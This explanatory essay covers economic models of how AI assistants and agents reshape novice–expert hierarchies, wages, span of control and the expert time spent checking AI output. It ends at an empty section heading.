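# How AI assistants change organizational hierarchies, and who checks AI work

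## How firms divide problems between novices and experts

In a knowledge hierarchy, less expert people do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more expert colleagues. Law firms, hospitals, consultancies and software teams often work this way. For example, an associate drafts a contract and asks a partner about the one unusual clause, and a resident treats the ordinary cases and calls the attending physician for the rest. Economists have had a formal model of such organizations since 2000. The model's main variables are how much the junior people know and how much of a senior person's time each of their questions takes.

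AI assistants (AI systems that advise or draft while a person stays in charge of the task) change this arrangement in two ways. They answer many of the questions that novices (junior or less expert staff) used to take to experts, and they produce drafts, code and analyses that somebody has to check. Experts may have more free time as a result, or less, which affects how many novices a firm hires and whether any of them become experts. This section starts with the model without AI, because the arguments about AI mostly build on it.

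### Why expertise is scarce

Much professional know-how is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down as rules. A senior engineer, for example, cannot list every sign of a failing design, so novices still need the engineer's help. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) argue that such knowledge is hard to write down because people acquire it through long observation of what works in practice and what fails.

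A person can apply the same knowledge to many cases without using it up, but has time for only so many in a day. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the field by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), treats this limit as the source of the whole organizational problem. A firm could train everyone to handle every problem, but that would be expensive, and most of the training would go unused most of the time. It could instead train most people for the common problems and let them ask about the others. The survey describes this second approach with the economist Harold Demsetz's phrase "Direction substitutes for education."

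When people can see at once who should handle a problem, they can take it straight to that person, as someone with a toothache goes to a dentist, and no hierarchy is needed. Often, though, matching problems to the people who can solve them is difficult, for instance because nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has tried it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows that the efficient arrangement is then for the people at the bottom to try every problem and pass up only the ones they can't solve. Passing a problem up is called escalation, and the whole arrangement is called management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job that way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

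Experts get fewer questions when novices learn the common problems and pass on only the rare ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 problems are common and 20 are rare, and the two sets take equally long to learn. The expert gets 20 questions if novices learn the common problems, but 80 if they learn the rare ones.

In this view, people's rank depends on what they know. Garicano (2025) summarizes this as "knowledge, not power" in his lecture slides, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*. Other economists explain hierarchies by the need to monitor people or give them incentives, and real firms surely have layers for those reasons too.

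### The basic model

Ide and Talamàs start with the simplest version of their model, before adding AI. Each novice spends one period on one problem, such as a support request or a contract. The problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows it beforehand. A novice with knowledge z solves every problem whose difficulty is below z, which is a share z of all problems, and can't solve the remaining share, 1 − z.

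The novice takes each unsolved problem to an expert. Each request uses a fraction h of the expert's period, called the helping cost, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The model accounts for tacit knowledge in this way, since the expert cannot give instructions in advance and the two have to discuss the problem before either knows whether the expert can solve it.

An expert with n novices receives n(1 − z) requests per period, each costing h. The expert's time is full when

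h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so that n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

The span of control, n, is the number of novices one expert can support. If novices have knowledge 0.6, each gets stuck on 40 percent of problems. If each request for help takes a tenth of the expert's period, the span is 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25. The expert then receives ten requests per period, which fill all of the expert's time.

Suppose this expert has knowledge 0.9. The expert solves the requests with difficulty between 0.6 and 0.9, which are 7.5 of the ten on average. The other 2.5 stay unsolved, so the team solves 22.5 of its 25 problems. If all 26 people had worked alone, the novices would have solved 15 problems and the expert 0.9, for a total of 15.9. The gain of 6.6 comes entirely from keeping the expert away from problems that novices can solve.

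The span moves a good deal with both quantities:

| Helping cost h | z = 0.4 | z = 0.6 | z = 0.8 | z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

An expert's span, the number of novices they can support, doubles when helping with each problem takes half as long. It also doubles when the share of problems novices leave unsolved halves, so the same increase in knowledge adds more people to the team when novices already know a lot. If helping takes a tenth of the time a novice spends on a problem, raising the share of problems novices solve from 60% to 70% adds about eight people, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds fifty.

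In the model, a novice's knowledge doesn't affect how many of their problems the team solves. Either the novice or the expert solves any problem below 0.9, so each novice finishes 0.9 problems on average whether z is 0.6 or 0.8. More knowledgeable novices need less help, so the expert can support more of them.

The arrangement stops being worthwhile when helping takes too long. For this expert and these novices, the break-even helping time is about 0.83. At that point, the expert can support only three novices, and the four of them would produce just as much working separately.

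### Who becomes an expert, and what it pays

So far the model has taken each person's position as given. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) let people differ in skill, decide how much to learn and join others in hierarchies. In their model, differences in knowledge and pay are wider than in an economy where everyone works alone. People with low skill learn less and earn less, relative to the others. They learn less because they have less reason to study for hard problems that they can pass up the hierarchy.

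Ide and Talamàs describe a simplified case in which firms have two layers and people's knowledge is fixed. The least knowledgeable people become novices and the most knowledgeable become experts. If helping takes enough of the experts' time, a group in the middle works alone. The better novices work with the better experts. Because good novices ask for help less often, an expert can support more of them, and the best experts' knowledge is most useful when it reaches the most people.

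Extra knowledge raises an expert's pay more when the expert leads a team. An expert who works alone and moves from knowledge 0.90 to 0.91 solves one more problem in a hundred, a gain of 0.01 per period. The same step gains 0.25 for an expert with 25 novices, because the extra knowledge applies to the whole team's problems. Competition among firms passes that gain on to the expert, so among experts pay rises with knowledge at a rate equal to the span of control. Among novices, pay rises more slowly than it would if they worked alone, because their knowledge only saves expert time. If helping takes little enough time that nobody chooses to work alone, novices and experts in this version all earn more than they would by themselves, though the people at the bottom lose ground in relative terms.

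When helping becomes easier, pay differences at the top of this scale widen further. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this to explain a pattern in American wages. From about 1986, the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew markedly, while the gap between the median and the 10th percentile shrank a little. In their explanation, better communication let top experts direct many people who know little, which hurt the fairly good people in the middle who used to work with those experts. They call this effect the shadow of superstars. The wage data alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the better-known one, in which computers and offshoring took over routine middle-paid jobs, because both predict much the same pattern. The survey also cites evidence that more knowledgeable partners in American law firms lead larger teams.

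### Cheaper information and cheaper communication

A firm also chooses how much its novices know, through training and tools. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, which the journal *Management Science* published the following year, give a short version of Garicano's model that includes this choice. Rank problems from the most common to the rarest, and let f(z) be the frequency of the problem at rank z. Teaching a novice one more kind of problem costs a. An expert's period costs the firm W, made up of pay and the expert's own training. The firm does best to go on teaching up to the point where

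a = h × f(z) × W.

The left side is the cost of one more lesson, and the right side is the value of the expert time it saves. Because f(z) falls as problems get rarer, each lesson saves less than the one before, until the saving is less than the cost.

Two kinds of technology have opposite effects on how much novices should know. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire (a lower a), novices should handle more problems themselves, and the span widens because they ask less. If asking takes less time (a lower h), teaching novices saves less of the expert's time, so the firm lets them know less and ask more. The effect on the span is then uncertain. Suppose again that all difficulties are equally likely, and that the expert's time per question (h) halves from 0.1 to 0.05. If the firm lets novices' knowledge drop from 0.6 to 0.2, the span stays at 25, because the expert answers twenty questions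 instead of ten but spends half as long on each.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two occupations. Nurses with better diagnostic information can treat complaints that used to need a doctor. Ambassadors once decided on war and peace by themselves, but since communication became fast, they have taken directions from home.

To test the idea, they combined a telephone survey of plant managers with a commercial database of the software and networks in use at industrial sites between 2000 and 2006. The survey, conducted in the summer of 2006, asked who actually made which decisions. The combined data covered about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They used two technologies as proxies for easier access to information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's data on stocks, orders and finances into one system, and computer-assisted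 design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps people on the factory floor solve production problems. They used internal data networks, or intranets, as a proxy for easier communication.

The main results matched the model's predictions. Plant managers had 0.19 of a standard deviation more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing where the firm used ERP, and less say, by nearly the same amount, where it had an intranet. These estimates adjust for country, industry, size, education and the number of computers. Where firms used CAD/CAM, production workers had more control over their own tasks and pace, and about 28 percent more people reported directly to the plant manager. Production workers had less control where firms had an intranet, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

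The strongest part of this evidence is that ERP and intranets are linked to autonomy in opposite directions. Firms with ERP are somewhat more likely to have an intranet as well, so a hidden trait such as good management could explain the results only if it raised autonomy through one and lowered it through the other. Rival theories do not fit easily either, because they predict that both technologies would move decisions in the same direction. Decisions should have moved down if the technologies simply made it easier for units to coordinate, and up if they simply gave headquarters more information about its plants.

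Bloom and colleagues also looked for variation in technology that was unrelated to how a firm was organized. For ERP, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader SAP has its headquarters, since firms nearby tended to adopt earlier. For intranets, they used national prices for leased data lines, which matter more in industries that rely on such networks. The effects kept the same signs, but the estimates were at least ten times as large as the simple ones. The ERP test used only 161 firms, and Bloom and colleagues concede that the instruments have less power than they would like. These tests therefore support the direction of the effects but provide little evidence about their size. The CAD/CAM result is also limited because only about 3 percent of the sample had the technology.

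This evidence comes from factories some twenty years ago, but the mechanism is general enough to apply to offices. If novices can rely on its answers, an AI assistant that helps them solve harder problems may act like ERP or CAD/CAM, by making knowledge easier to get. Novices should then ask for less help, and each manager should be able to supervise more people. Ide and Talamàs build on the same foundation, modeling AI as extra workers or advisers with a fixed level of knowledge.

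### Helping and checking

In the basic model, novices know when they can't solve a problem, and they ask an expert for help. The expert never has to look at the problems novices solve themselves, which makes a span of 25 novices per expert possible.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI errors to a model of how firms divide problems between novices and experts. It starts from the observation that a wrong answer from generative AI looks just like a right one to anyone without expertise in the subject. Firms therefore can't assume that novices using AI will know when to ask for help. Someone competent has to look for the errors, which means reading the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

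If every novice in the earlier team of 25 has an AI assistant that always produces an answer, the ten requests per period disappear, and the expert has no work left. If the expert must now check all 25 answers, checking fills the whole period once each check takes 0.04 of it, less than half the time a request used to take. In general, checking every answer takes more of the expert's time than helping did whenever one check takes longer than h(1 − z).

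Requests for help fall as novices learn more, but the time needed to check all of the team's work depends on how much the team produces. If an AI assistant doubles the team's output, checking takes twice as long, whether the assistant gets one answer in five wrong or one in fifty.

Human novices can also be confidently wrong, and partners checked associates' drafts long before AI. The basic model leaves out this checking, which was a tolerable simplification as long as novices took far longer to write a draft than partners took to read it.

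Novices could do some of the checking, but Xu and colleagues assume people can verify answers only within their own area of knowledge. With knowledge of 0.6, the 25 novices can judge about 15 of the answers. The other ten are for problems they would once have taken to the expert. They used to recognize those problems by getting stuck on them, which may not happen when AI gives them a finished answer.

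## The view that AI frees experts for harder problems

If AI passes the problems it can't solve to experts, as human novices do, experts can leave it the routine work and spend their time on the harder ones. Ide and Talamàs make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 *Journal of Political Economy* paper, which supplied the basic model. They add AI to an economy of novices and experts and work out which jobs people move to and what they earn. They find that people at the very top earn more when AI can do tasks by itself but still knows less than they do.

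### One AI in many copies

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into extra workers. One unit of computing power runs one copy of the AI for a period, and the copy can do whatever a person with the same knowledge could do. A copy that carries out a whole task is an AI agent. They call AI autonomous if it can both carry out whole tasks and advise, and non-autonomous if it can only advise.

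All copies of the AI have the same knowledge, q, so each solves a share q of all problems. Their knowledge is the same because firms can run any model on the general-purpose hardware they rent, so they choose the best one. Firms use a weaker model only if it needs much less compute.

Compute is also abundant relative to human time, meaning that there are more copies than people could ever work with. Problems worth attempting are more plentiful still, so there is work for everyone, including people who know less than the AI. Firms can then take five forms:

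| Type of firm | Who tries each problem first | Who handles the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | A person | Nobody |
| One AI agent alone | AI | Nobody |
| Human team | Human novices | A human expert |
| Automated bottom layer | AI agents | A human expert |
| Automated top layer | Human novices | An AI assistant |

AI in both layers would be pointless, because the AI on top could not solve anything that an identical copy had failed to solve.

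Let r be the rent for one copy of the AI, w(z) the pay of a novice with knowledge z, w(s) the pay of an expert with knowledge s, and n the span of control from the basic model. A solved problem is worth 1. A firm that automates the bottom layer makes a profit of

n(q) × (s − r) − w(s).

Each of its n(q) agents tries one problem, and the expert's help raises the share solved from q to s. A firm that automates the top layer makes

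n(z) × (q − w(z)) − r.

Here one AI assistant raises the novices' success rate from z to q.

There are too few people to work with every copy of the AI, so some copies must work alone, and each of those produces q. Firms bid for copies until the rent equals that output, so r = q. Competition also drives profits to zero, so an expert in charge of AI agents earns n(q) × (s − q). Suppose a request for help takes a tenth of the expert's period and the AI solves 90 percent of problems. The expert can then oversee 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 agents. An expert with knowledge s = 0.95 raises the agents' output from 90 solved problems to 95 and earns 5, compared with 0.95 for working alone.

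### Basic and advanced AI

Ide and Talamàs call autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a novice before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was an expert. The same system can be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, because becoming an expert takes more knowledge where the population knows more or communicates more easily.

They illustrate both cases with an economy in which people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each request for help takes half of an expert's time in a period. Before AI, the 24 percent of people with knowledge above 0.76 are experts.

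Basic AI with a knowledge level of 0.425 raises that share to 47 percent. It supplies cheap routine labor, which makes more teams profitable. Each new team needs an expert, and firms fill these posts with the most knowledgeable of the former novices.

The people who remain novices become less productive. AI is now the most capable worker in the bottom layer, so the best experts supervise AI agents, and human novices get help from the newly promoted experts. The expert who helps the least knowledgeable novices can now solve only 53 percent of problems, down from 76 percent. The largest span of control also falls, from about 8 to about 3.5, because the novices who needed the least help have left the bottom layer.

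However, basic AI doesn't give the top experts harder problems. Before AI, the most knowledgeable expert led the best novices, who referred only problems with difficulty above 0.76 to the expert. With basic AI, this expert leads AI agents, which refer every problem above 0.425, so the expert's average problem gets easier. The former novices are the ones who move on to harder problems.

Advanced AI, by contrast, moves some experts back to routine work. With knowledge of 0.85, it is a better adviser than experts with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85, so they return to routine work and the share of experts falls from 24 to 15 percent. The least knowledgeable third of the population takes its problems to AI, while the top 5 percent supervise AI agents. Everyone in between works in human teams.

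All the remaining experts support more capable workers, human or AI, who ask for help less often and with harder problems. This case fits the view best. If AI is advanced enough, the largest firms consist of one expert and many AI agents, so they produce a great deal with hardly any employees.

### Who gains, and why autonomy matters

The table shows pay for the least and most knowledgeable people in the same example, calculated from the model. Pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem per period.

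| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI, basic (q = 0.425) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI, advanced (q = 0.85) | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice-only AI, basic (q = 0.425) | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice-only AI, advanced (q = 0.85) | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI raises the pay of the most knowledgeable people because it gives them cheap labor to supervise. This result requires that help took so little time that nobody chose to work alone before AI. It also requires that AI can't solve every problem, because otherwise it would have none to pass up to them.

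In this example, the least knowledgeable people lose from basic autonomous AI but gain from advanced autonomous AI, which gives them a better adviser than they had. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, because a rented copy can replace them exactly. With the advanced AI, everyone with knowledge between 0.63 and 0.95 earns less than before, including many former experts, so the gains for experts are concentrated among a small group.

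If AI can only advise, a copy with nobody to advise produces nothing. There are more copies than people who need them, so the rent for a copy falls to zero, and novices who use the AI keep the full value of its help. They also face no competition from AI for routine work. For both reasons, advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable more than autonomous AI does. Top experts do worse with it than with autonomous AI, because it can't do routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser. In this example they also earn less than they did before AI, but that isn't always the case.

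Total output is still higher when AI is autonomous, because the spare copies work instead of sitting idle. People's combined pay is also higher than before AI. Firms could have left everyone in their old teams and run all the copies separately, so they combine people and AI only where that adds output. The owners of compute earn the same rent either way, so the extra output goes to people. A government that limits AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality but also total output.

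In slides from November 2025, Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between AI that advises and AI that does routine work to explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI at work. Experiments in customer support and similar jobs, which find the largest gains among the least skilled, mostly test AI that advises. Studies that find gains for the most knowledgeable people arguably concern AI that does routine work. This explanation is plausible, but the studies were not designed to compare degrees of autonomy, which Ide and Talamàs say researchers need to measure.

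There is less direct evidence that people move to harder work. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of more than 200 mergers-and-acquisitions lawyers, most of whom agreed that automating tasks such as document review lets junior lawyers do more complex work. Litera, which ran the survey, sells legal technology, and the survey collected opinions about how work changes without measuring how much work shifted.

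### What changes when compute is free

The model assumes that compute is plentiful compared with human time but scarce compared with the problems worth solving. Garicano examines the second half of that assumption in his November 2025 discussion of the paper at the Bank of Spain. He asks what would happen if there were more compute than problems to use it on, and sets out the outcomes for basic and expert-level AI:

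| | Compute scarcer than problems | More compute than problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | AI displaces novices and complements experts | People who know no more than the AI leave work; top experts gain |
| Autonomous, expert-level | AI works with people, much as an assistant would | AI does most tasks, perhaps with no human contribution |
| Advice only, basic | Novices do the work and ask AI about harder problems | The same |
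| Advice only, expert-level | Everyone works with AI and produces about the same | The same, with pay differences compressed |

As long as there is too little compute to attempt every problem, each copy of the AI has a price, because it could be solving another problem on its own. A person who knows less than the AI still adds output by attempting a problthat would otherwise go untried. If the AI is strong enough, the resulting arrangement is therefore much the same whether it can act alone or only advise, and people work with its help.

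Once AI copies outnumber problems, idle copies push the rent to zero and problems become scarce. A firm then has no reason to give a problem to a person who would solve it 60 percent of the time when a free AI agent would solve it 90 percent of the time. Ide and Talamàs find the same result in an extension of their model, where everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. The hierarchy remains above that level, and the most knowledgeable people work on the problems the AI fails to solve.

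Autonomy therefore matters most when compute is free. Garicano calls free, autonomous, expert-level AI "Full dystopia (or utopia?)", while AI that only advises keeps people in work and narrows the differences between them. His slides don't work out how quickly an economy would reach these outcomes. They do show that the optimistic result for experts depends on AI continuing to fail at something they can do, and that the result for everyone else also depends on AI not using up the supply of problems.

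### When people and AI know different things

In the 2025 model, an expert who knows more than the AI can solve every problem the AI can, plus others. But real AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) therefore give each problem two dimensions of difficulty. AI is stronger than people in one dimension and weaker in the other, and solving a problem takes enough knowledge in both. In this model, AI tries every problem first and refers the ones it can't solve to a person.

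They also remove the advantage that made hierarchies worthwhile in the earlier model, where helping took less time than doing the whole task. Here a referral takes a person as long as starting a new problem. The hierarchy can still be worthwhile because the AI changes which problems reach the person.

In an example using the proportions from one of the paper's proofs, the person and the AI can both solve 10 of 100 problems, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. A person who picks problems at random solves 30 percent of them. A person who works only on the 60 problems the AI fails to solve succeeds on 20, or 33 percent. The rate is higher because the AI removes 30 problems the person could not have solved and only 10 that the person could have. When compute is abundant, the person's pay equals this success rate on the problems the AI refers.

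Suppose the AI improves where it used to be weak, and learns to solve 5 of the 20 problems that only the person could solve and 20 of the 40 that nobody could. It refers fewer problems to the person, but pay goes up because the person now solves 15 of 35 referrals (43 percent), up from 20 of 60 (33 percent). If the AI had instead learned 4 problems from each group, the rate would have dropped to 16 of 52 (31 percent). This kind of improvement raises pay when it removes a larger share of the referrals that nobody could solve than of the ones the person could.

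This holds only if the person can't build on what the AI has done. Some of the 40 unsolved problems need the AI's strength in one dimension and the person's in the other. If the two could combine their knowledge perfectly, they would already be solving those problems together. Any problem the AI newly mastered by improving in its weak dimension would be one where the person's help had been useful, so pay would fall. Improvements in the AI's strong dimension raise pay in either case.

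*The Turing Valley* strengthens the case for experts in one respect by showing that AI can become more general without making them less valuable. It also warns against the common practice of measuring people's contribution by how much their help raises AI's success rate. In the paper's example where pay rises, this gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15.

In this version, experts get the problems the AI is bad at. These aren't necessarily harder, and some may be easy for a person.

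### When someone has to look for the failures

All these versions keep the basic model's assumption that only unsolved problems reach the expert. Under this assumption, one expert can support 100 agents that solve 90 percent of problems, because the 10 unsolved problems take a tenth of a period each and so fill the expert's time.

If the failures look like successes, the expert has to inspect all 100 outputs to find them. Suppose each inspection takes 0.02 periods, a fifth of the time needed to fix a failure. The inspections then take 2 periods, twice the time the expert has, and fixing the 10 failures takes another period.

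The team must shrink to fit. If each check takes time c, one expert can support

n = 1/(c + h(1 − q))

agents, which comes to 33 here. The number matters less than how it changes as AI improves. The table assumes an expert who can solve every problem, with the same helping and checking times. The expert's contribution is the number of extra problems solved per period, compared with letting the agents work alone.

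| Share of problems AI solves | Agents per expert if failures are visible | Agents per expert if every output needs a check | Contribution if failures are visible | Contribution if every output needs a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 33 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 48 | 10 | 0.5 |

When failures are visible, better AI makes them rarer, but the team grows to match, so the expert still spends the whole period on ten problems that need an expert. When the expert has to check every output, the team can't exceed 50 agents however good the AI is, and the expert spends more of the period reading correct answers as the AI improves. At a success rate of about 98 percent, supervising the agents adds no more than the single problem the expert could have solved alone. A firm in this model would then stop checking and accept the errors.

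That choice looks reasonable only because the model assumes a wrong answer is no worse than a missing one. But a faulty contract or a security hole can do far more damage than a correct answer is worth. With AI that is right 99 percent of the time, checking becomes worthwhile again once the damage from a wrong answer reaches about 1.1 times the value of a right one. The expert would then be busy and useful, but mostly in checking the AI's work.

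*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the effort of checking in a model of a single worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. With AI, the worker has to consider this effort as well as the effort of doing the task. More thorough checks take more effort, because obvious errors are easy to spot, while others require redoing the calculation or asking a specialist. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked, or to not using AI at all. Ide and Talamàs's model has no such abrupt switches because nobody in it checks the AI's work.

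There is also evidence that people overlook failures even when they look for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read the agent's step-by-step record. A redesigned display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The studies used question-answering tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often specialists miss errors in their own field. They suggest that a firm can't make failures visible just by showing people more of what the agent did.

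The optimistic view can hold even if some failures aren't obvious. Suppose the AI could mark 20 of its 100 outputs as doubtful, and those 20 included all ten failures. Checking the 20 would take 0.4 of a period and fixing the failures would take a full one, so the expert could support 71 agents. Some failures are also easy to notice, such as a program that won't run. This is more common in software than in most professions, since a contract with a missing clause reads fine until someone relies on it. The model's prediction for experts should therefore hold best where failures are easy to detect automatically, or where the AI reliably flags the outputs it may have gotten wrong.

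Firms that automate the top layer have a different problem. Their novices do the work and take their hardest questions to an AI that knows more than they do. In the model, novices benefit from this, especially if the AI can only advise. But these firms employ no human experts, so if the advice is wrong, nobody there has the knowledge to notice.

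## The view that the choice of deployment decides who checks

In the March 2026 version of their model, Xu and colleagues require someone competent to check every AI output, which rules out firms where nobody can judge the AI's answers. Because every output is checked, the model can show whose time the checking uses. In the first version, from June 2025, firms could skip the checks.

Who checks an AI's work depends on how the firm deploys the AI. The firm can use it for automation, where the AI does a task by itself, or for augmentation, where the AI extends what a person can do. It can also place the AI among the novices or among the experts. In one of the four combinations, novices check the AI's work, and the firm looks for more knowledgeable novices than before. In the other three, experts check it, and the firm accepts less knowledgeable novices than before.

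### The firm before AI

As in the basic model, a solved problem is worth 1, and a novice with knowledge z solves a share z of problems alone and takes the rest to an expert, at a helping cost of h. Here, though, experts know everything, so the firm solves every problem.

The firm chooses how much its novices should know. Someone with knowledge z costs w + ½kz² per period, where w is basic pay and k is the premium for knowledge, so each further step of knowledge costs more than the one before. An expert has knowledge 1 and costs W = w + ½k. The firm's profit per problem is

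1 − (w + ½kz²) − W(1 − z)h.

The first bracket is the novice's pay, and the last term is the cost of the expert time spent on the novice's questions. Profit is highest where kz = hW, meaning that slightly more knowledge costs as much as the expert time it saves. Bloom and colleagues used the same rule to determine how much a firm should teach its novices.

If k = 0.8, w = 0.25 and h = 0.8, an expert costs 0.65 per period, and the best level of novice knowledge also happens to be 0.65. Each novice takes 35 percent of problems to an expert, which uses an average of 0.28 of a period of expert time per problem, so one expert can support about 3.6 novices. This number is small because answering a request for help takes an expert nearly as long as a novice spends on a whole problem. The example illustrates the direction of the effects, and its numbers are not estimates for any real firm.

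### Who checks in each deployment

The AI gives a wrong answer with probability e, however hard the problem is. Checking one answer takes c periods, and r stands for the AI's capability. (The paper uses other letters: t_c for the helping cost, t_v for the time a check takes, and h for the error rate.)

| Deployment | What the AI does | Who checks | Knowledge the firm wants in novices | Span of control as capability grows |
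|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, novice layer | Does the easiest problems by itself | Novices | More | May narrow at first, then widens |
| Augmentation, novice layer | Helps novices with problems beyond their knowledge | Experts | Less | May narrow at first, then widens |
| Automation, expert layer | Answers novices' questions | Experts | Less | Drops on adoption, then widens |
| Augmentation, expert layer | Makes experts' consultations shorter | The expert using it | Less | May narrow at first, then widens |

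This pattern follows from the assumption that people can judge answers only within their own knowledge. When AI automates work in the novice layer, it handles the easiest problems, and novices can check the results because they could have solved those problems themselves. When an assistant helps novices with problems they can't solve, they can't judge its answers, so an expert has to check them.

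Who checks the AI's work therefore depends less on whether the AI works alone than on whether novices can handle the problems it works on. A coding agent that writes a program no junior developer could write is automation in the ordinary sense. In this model, though, the firm would need junior developers who know as much as the agent, or would have to send the program to a senior developer.

The model also takes the deployment as given. In practice, a firm's liability and its existing software and staff may decide the deployment before anyone considers who will check the AI's work.

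### An AI assistant for novices

With an AI assistant of capability r, novices can produce an answer to a share r of the problems beyond their own knowledge. They take the remaining 1 − r to an expert, as before. An expert checks every answer the assistant helped with and then helps the novice correct the wrong ones. Profit becomes

1 − (w + ½kz²) − W(1 − z)[r(c + eh) + (1 − r)h].

The term in square brackets is the average time an expert spends on a problem the novice can't solve alone. Adopting the assistant is worthwhile if checking and correcting its work takes less of this time than helping the novice did. This requires c + eh < h, so the error rate e must be below 1 − c/h.

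If a check takes 0.3 of a period, that limit is 62.5 percent, so the firm could gain even from an assistant that is wrong more than half the time. This is because a check takes much less time than a request for help and never misses an error.

The table shows what happens when the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and the firm adjusts its hiring to suit.

| | Before AI | Capability 0.3 | Capability 0.44 | Capability 0.9 |
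|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of novices | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Expert time per problem | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.277 |
| – helping | 0.280 | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.053 |
| – checking | 0 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| – correcting | 0 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Novices per expert | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.61 |

A modestly capable assistant makes experts busier, while a very capable one leaves them about as busy as before AI but changes what they do. At capability 0.9, experts spend 64 percent of their time checking, 17 percent correcting, and 19 percent helping, which used to be their whole job.

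Hiring keeps expert time up. If the firm had kept its old novices, expert time would have dropped to 0.24 at capability 0.3 and to 0.15 at capability 0.9. But once the assistant makes each unsolved problem cheaper to deal with, the firm saves less by paying for novices' knowledge, so it hires people who know less. Novice pay falls from 0.42 to 0.37 and then to 0.30. These novices bring more problems to the experts, either as questions or as AI answers to check.

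Expert time first rises and later falls because of how these two changes combine. When the average time per unsolved problem falls by 10 percent, the firm lets novices' knowledge fall by 10 percent too. If that knowledge starts at 0.65, the share of problems novices can't solve alone rises from 35 to 41.5 percent. That is an increase of almost a fifth, which outweighs the time saved per problem. If it starts at 0.34, the share rises from 66 to 69 percent, an increase of only about a twentieth, so experts spend less time overall. The turning point comes when novices can solve half of the problems alone, which in this example happens at capability 0.44.

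Better reliability has the same mixed effect. At capability 0.9, halving the error rate to 5 percent cuts expert time from 0.277 to 0.265. At capability 0.3, it raises expert time very slightly, because the firm again responds by hiring less knowledgeable novices.

### AI that takes over routine problems

Automation in the novice layer gives the AI the easiest share r of all problems. Novices check each result, redo the wrong ones, which takes d periods each, and work on the remaining problems themselves. They still take whatever they can't solve to an expert. Profit is now

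1 − (w + ½kz²)[(1 − r) + r(c + ed)] − W(1 − z)h,

and novices must know at least as much as the AI covers, so z can't be lower than r. The square bracket is the novice time the firm needs per problem. A check and a redo are each quicker than doing the problem from scratch, but together they take longer, so every AI error costs the firm time.

Automation is worthwhile if it saves novice time overall, which requires c + ed < 1, or an error rate e below (1 − c)/d. The limit is stricter when the AI covers problems that the firm's novices couldn't solve before, because the firm must then pay for more knowledge just to check the AI's work.

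Suppose the AI does the easiest 30 percent of problems, gets 10 percent of those wrong, and redoing a problem takes 0.8 of a period. Per problem, novices spend an average of 0.70 of a period on their own work, 0.09 on checking the AI's work and 0.024 on redoing its errors, or 0.814 in total. The firm now wants novices with knowledge of about 0.80, up from 0.65. Expert time per problem falls from 0.28 to about 0.16, and each expert can support about five novices.

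The firm wants more knowledgeable novices because it needs fewer of them. It pays for only 0.814 of a novice per problem, so extra knowledge costs less per problem but saves as much expert time as before. The novices don't need this extra knowledge for checking, since novices with knowledge 0.65 could already judge answers to the easiest 30 percent of problems.

Checking determines novices' knowledge requirement only in harsher conditions. For example, if a check takes half a period and the AI is wrong 40 percent of the time, novices' knowledge has to keep pace with the AI's once the AI does more than about three-quarters of the problems.

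In the original example, the hierarchy disappears before that happens. When the AI does more than about 56 percent of problems, the firm prefers to hire only people who know everything and has no separate layer of experts. The term "novice" hardly fits these workers, who would be a small group of specialists checking AI output and doing the harder problems themselves.

A capability of 0.3 means different things in the two deployments, so comparing them at that value doesn't show that automation relieves experts while augmentation burdens them. In automation, the AI does 30 percent of all problems. In augmentation, it helps with 30 percent of the problems novices can't solve. That is only 14 percent of all problems in the example, and they are harder ones. Nothing in the model implies that a system with a capability of 0.3 in one deployment would have the same capability in the other.

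In the revised model, automation in the novice layer always raises the knowledge a firm looks for when hiring, regardless of this comparison. The paper offers this as one reason for the recent decline in junior hiring. In the next case, automation elsewhere in the firm has the opposite effect.

### AI in the expert layer

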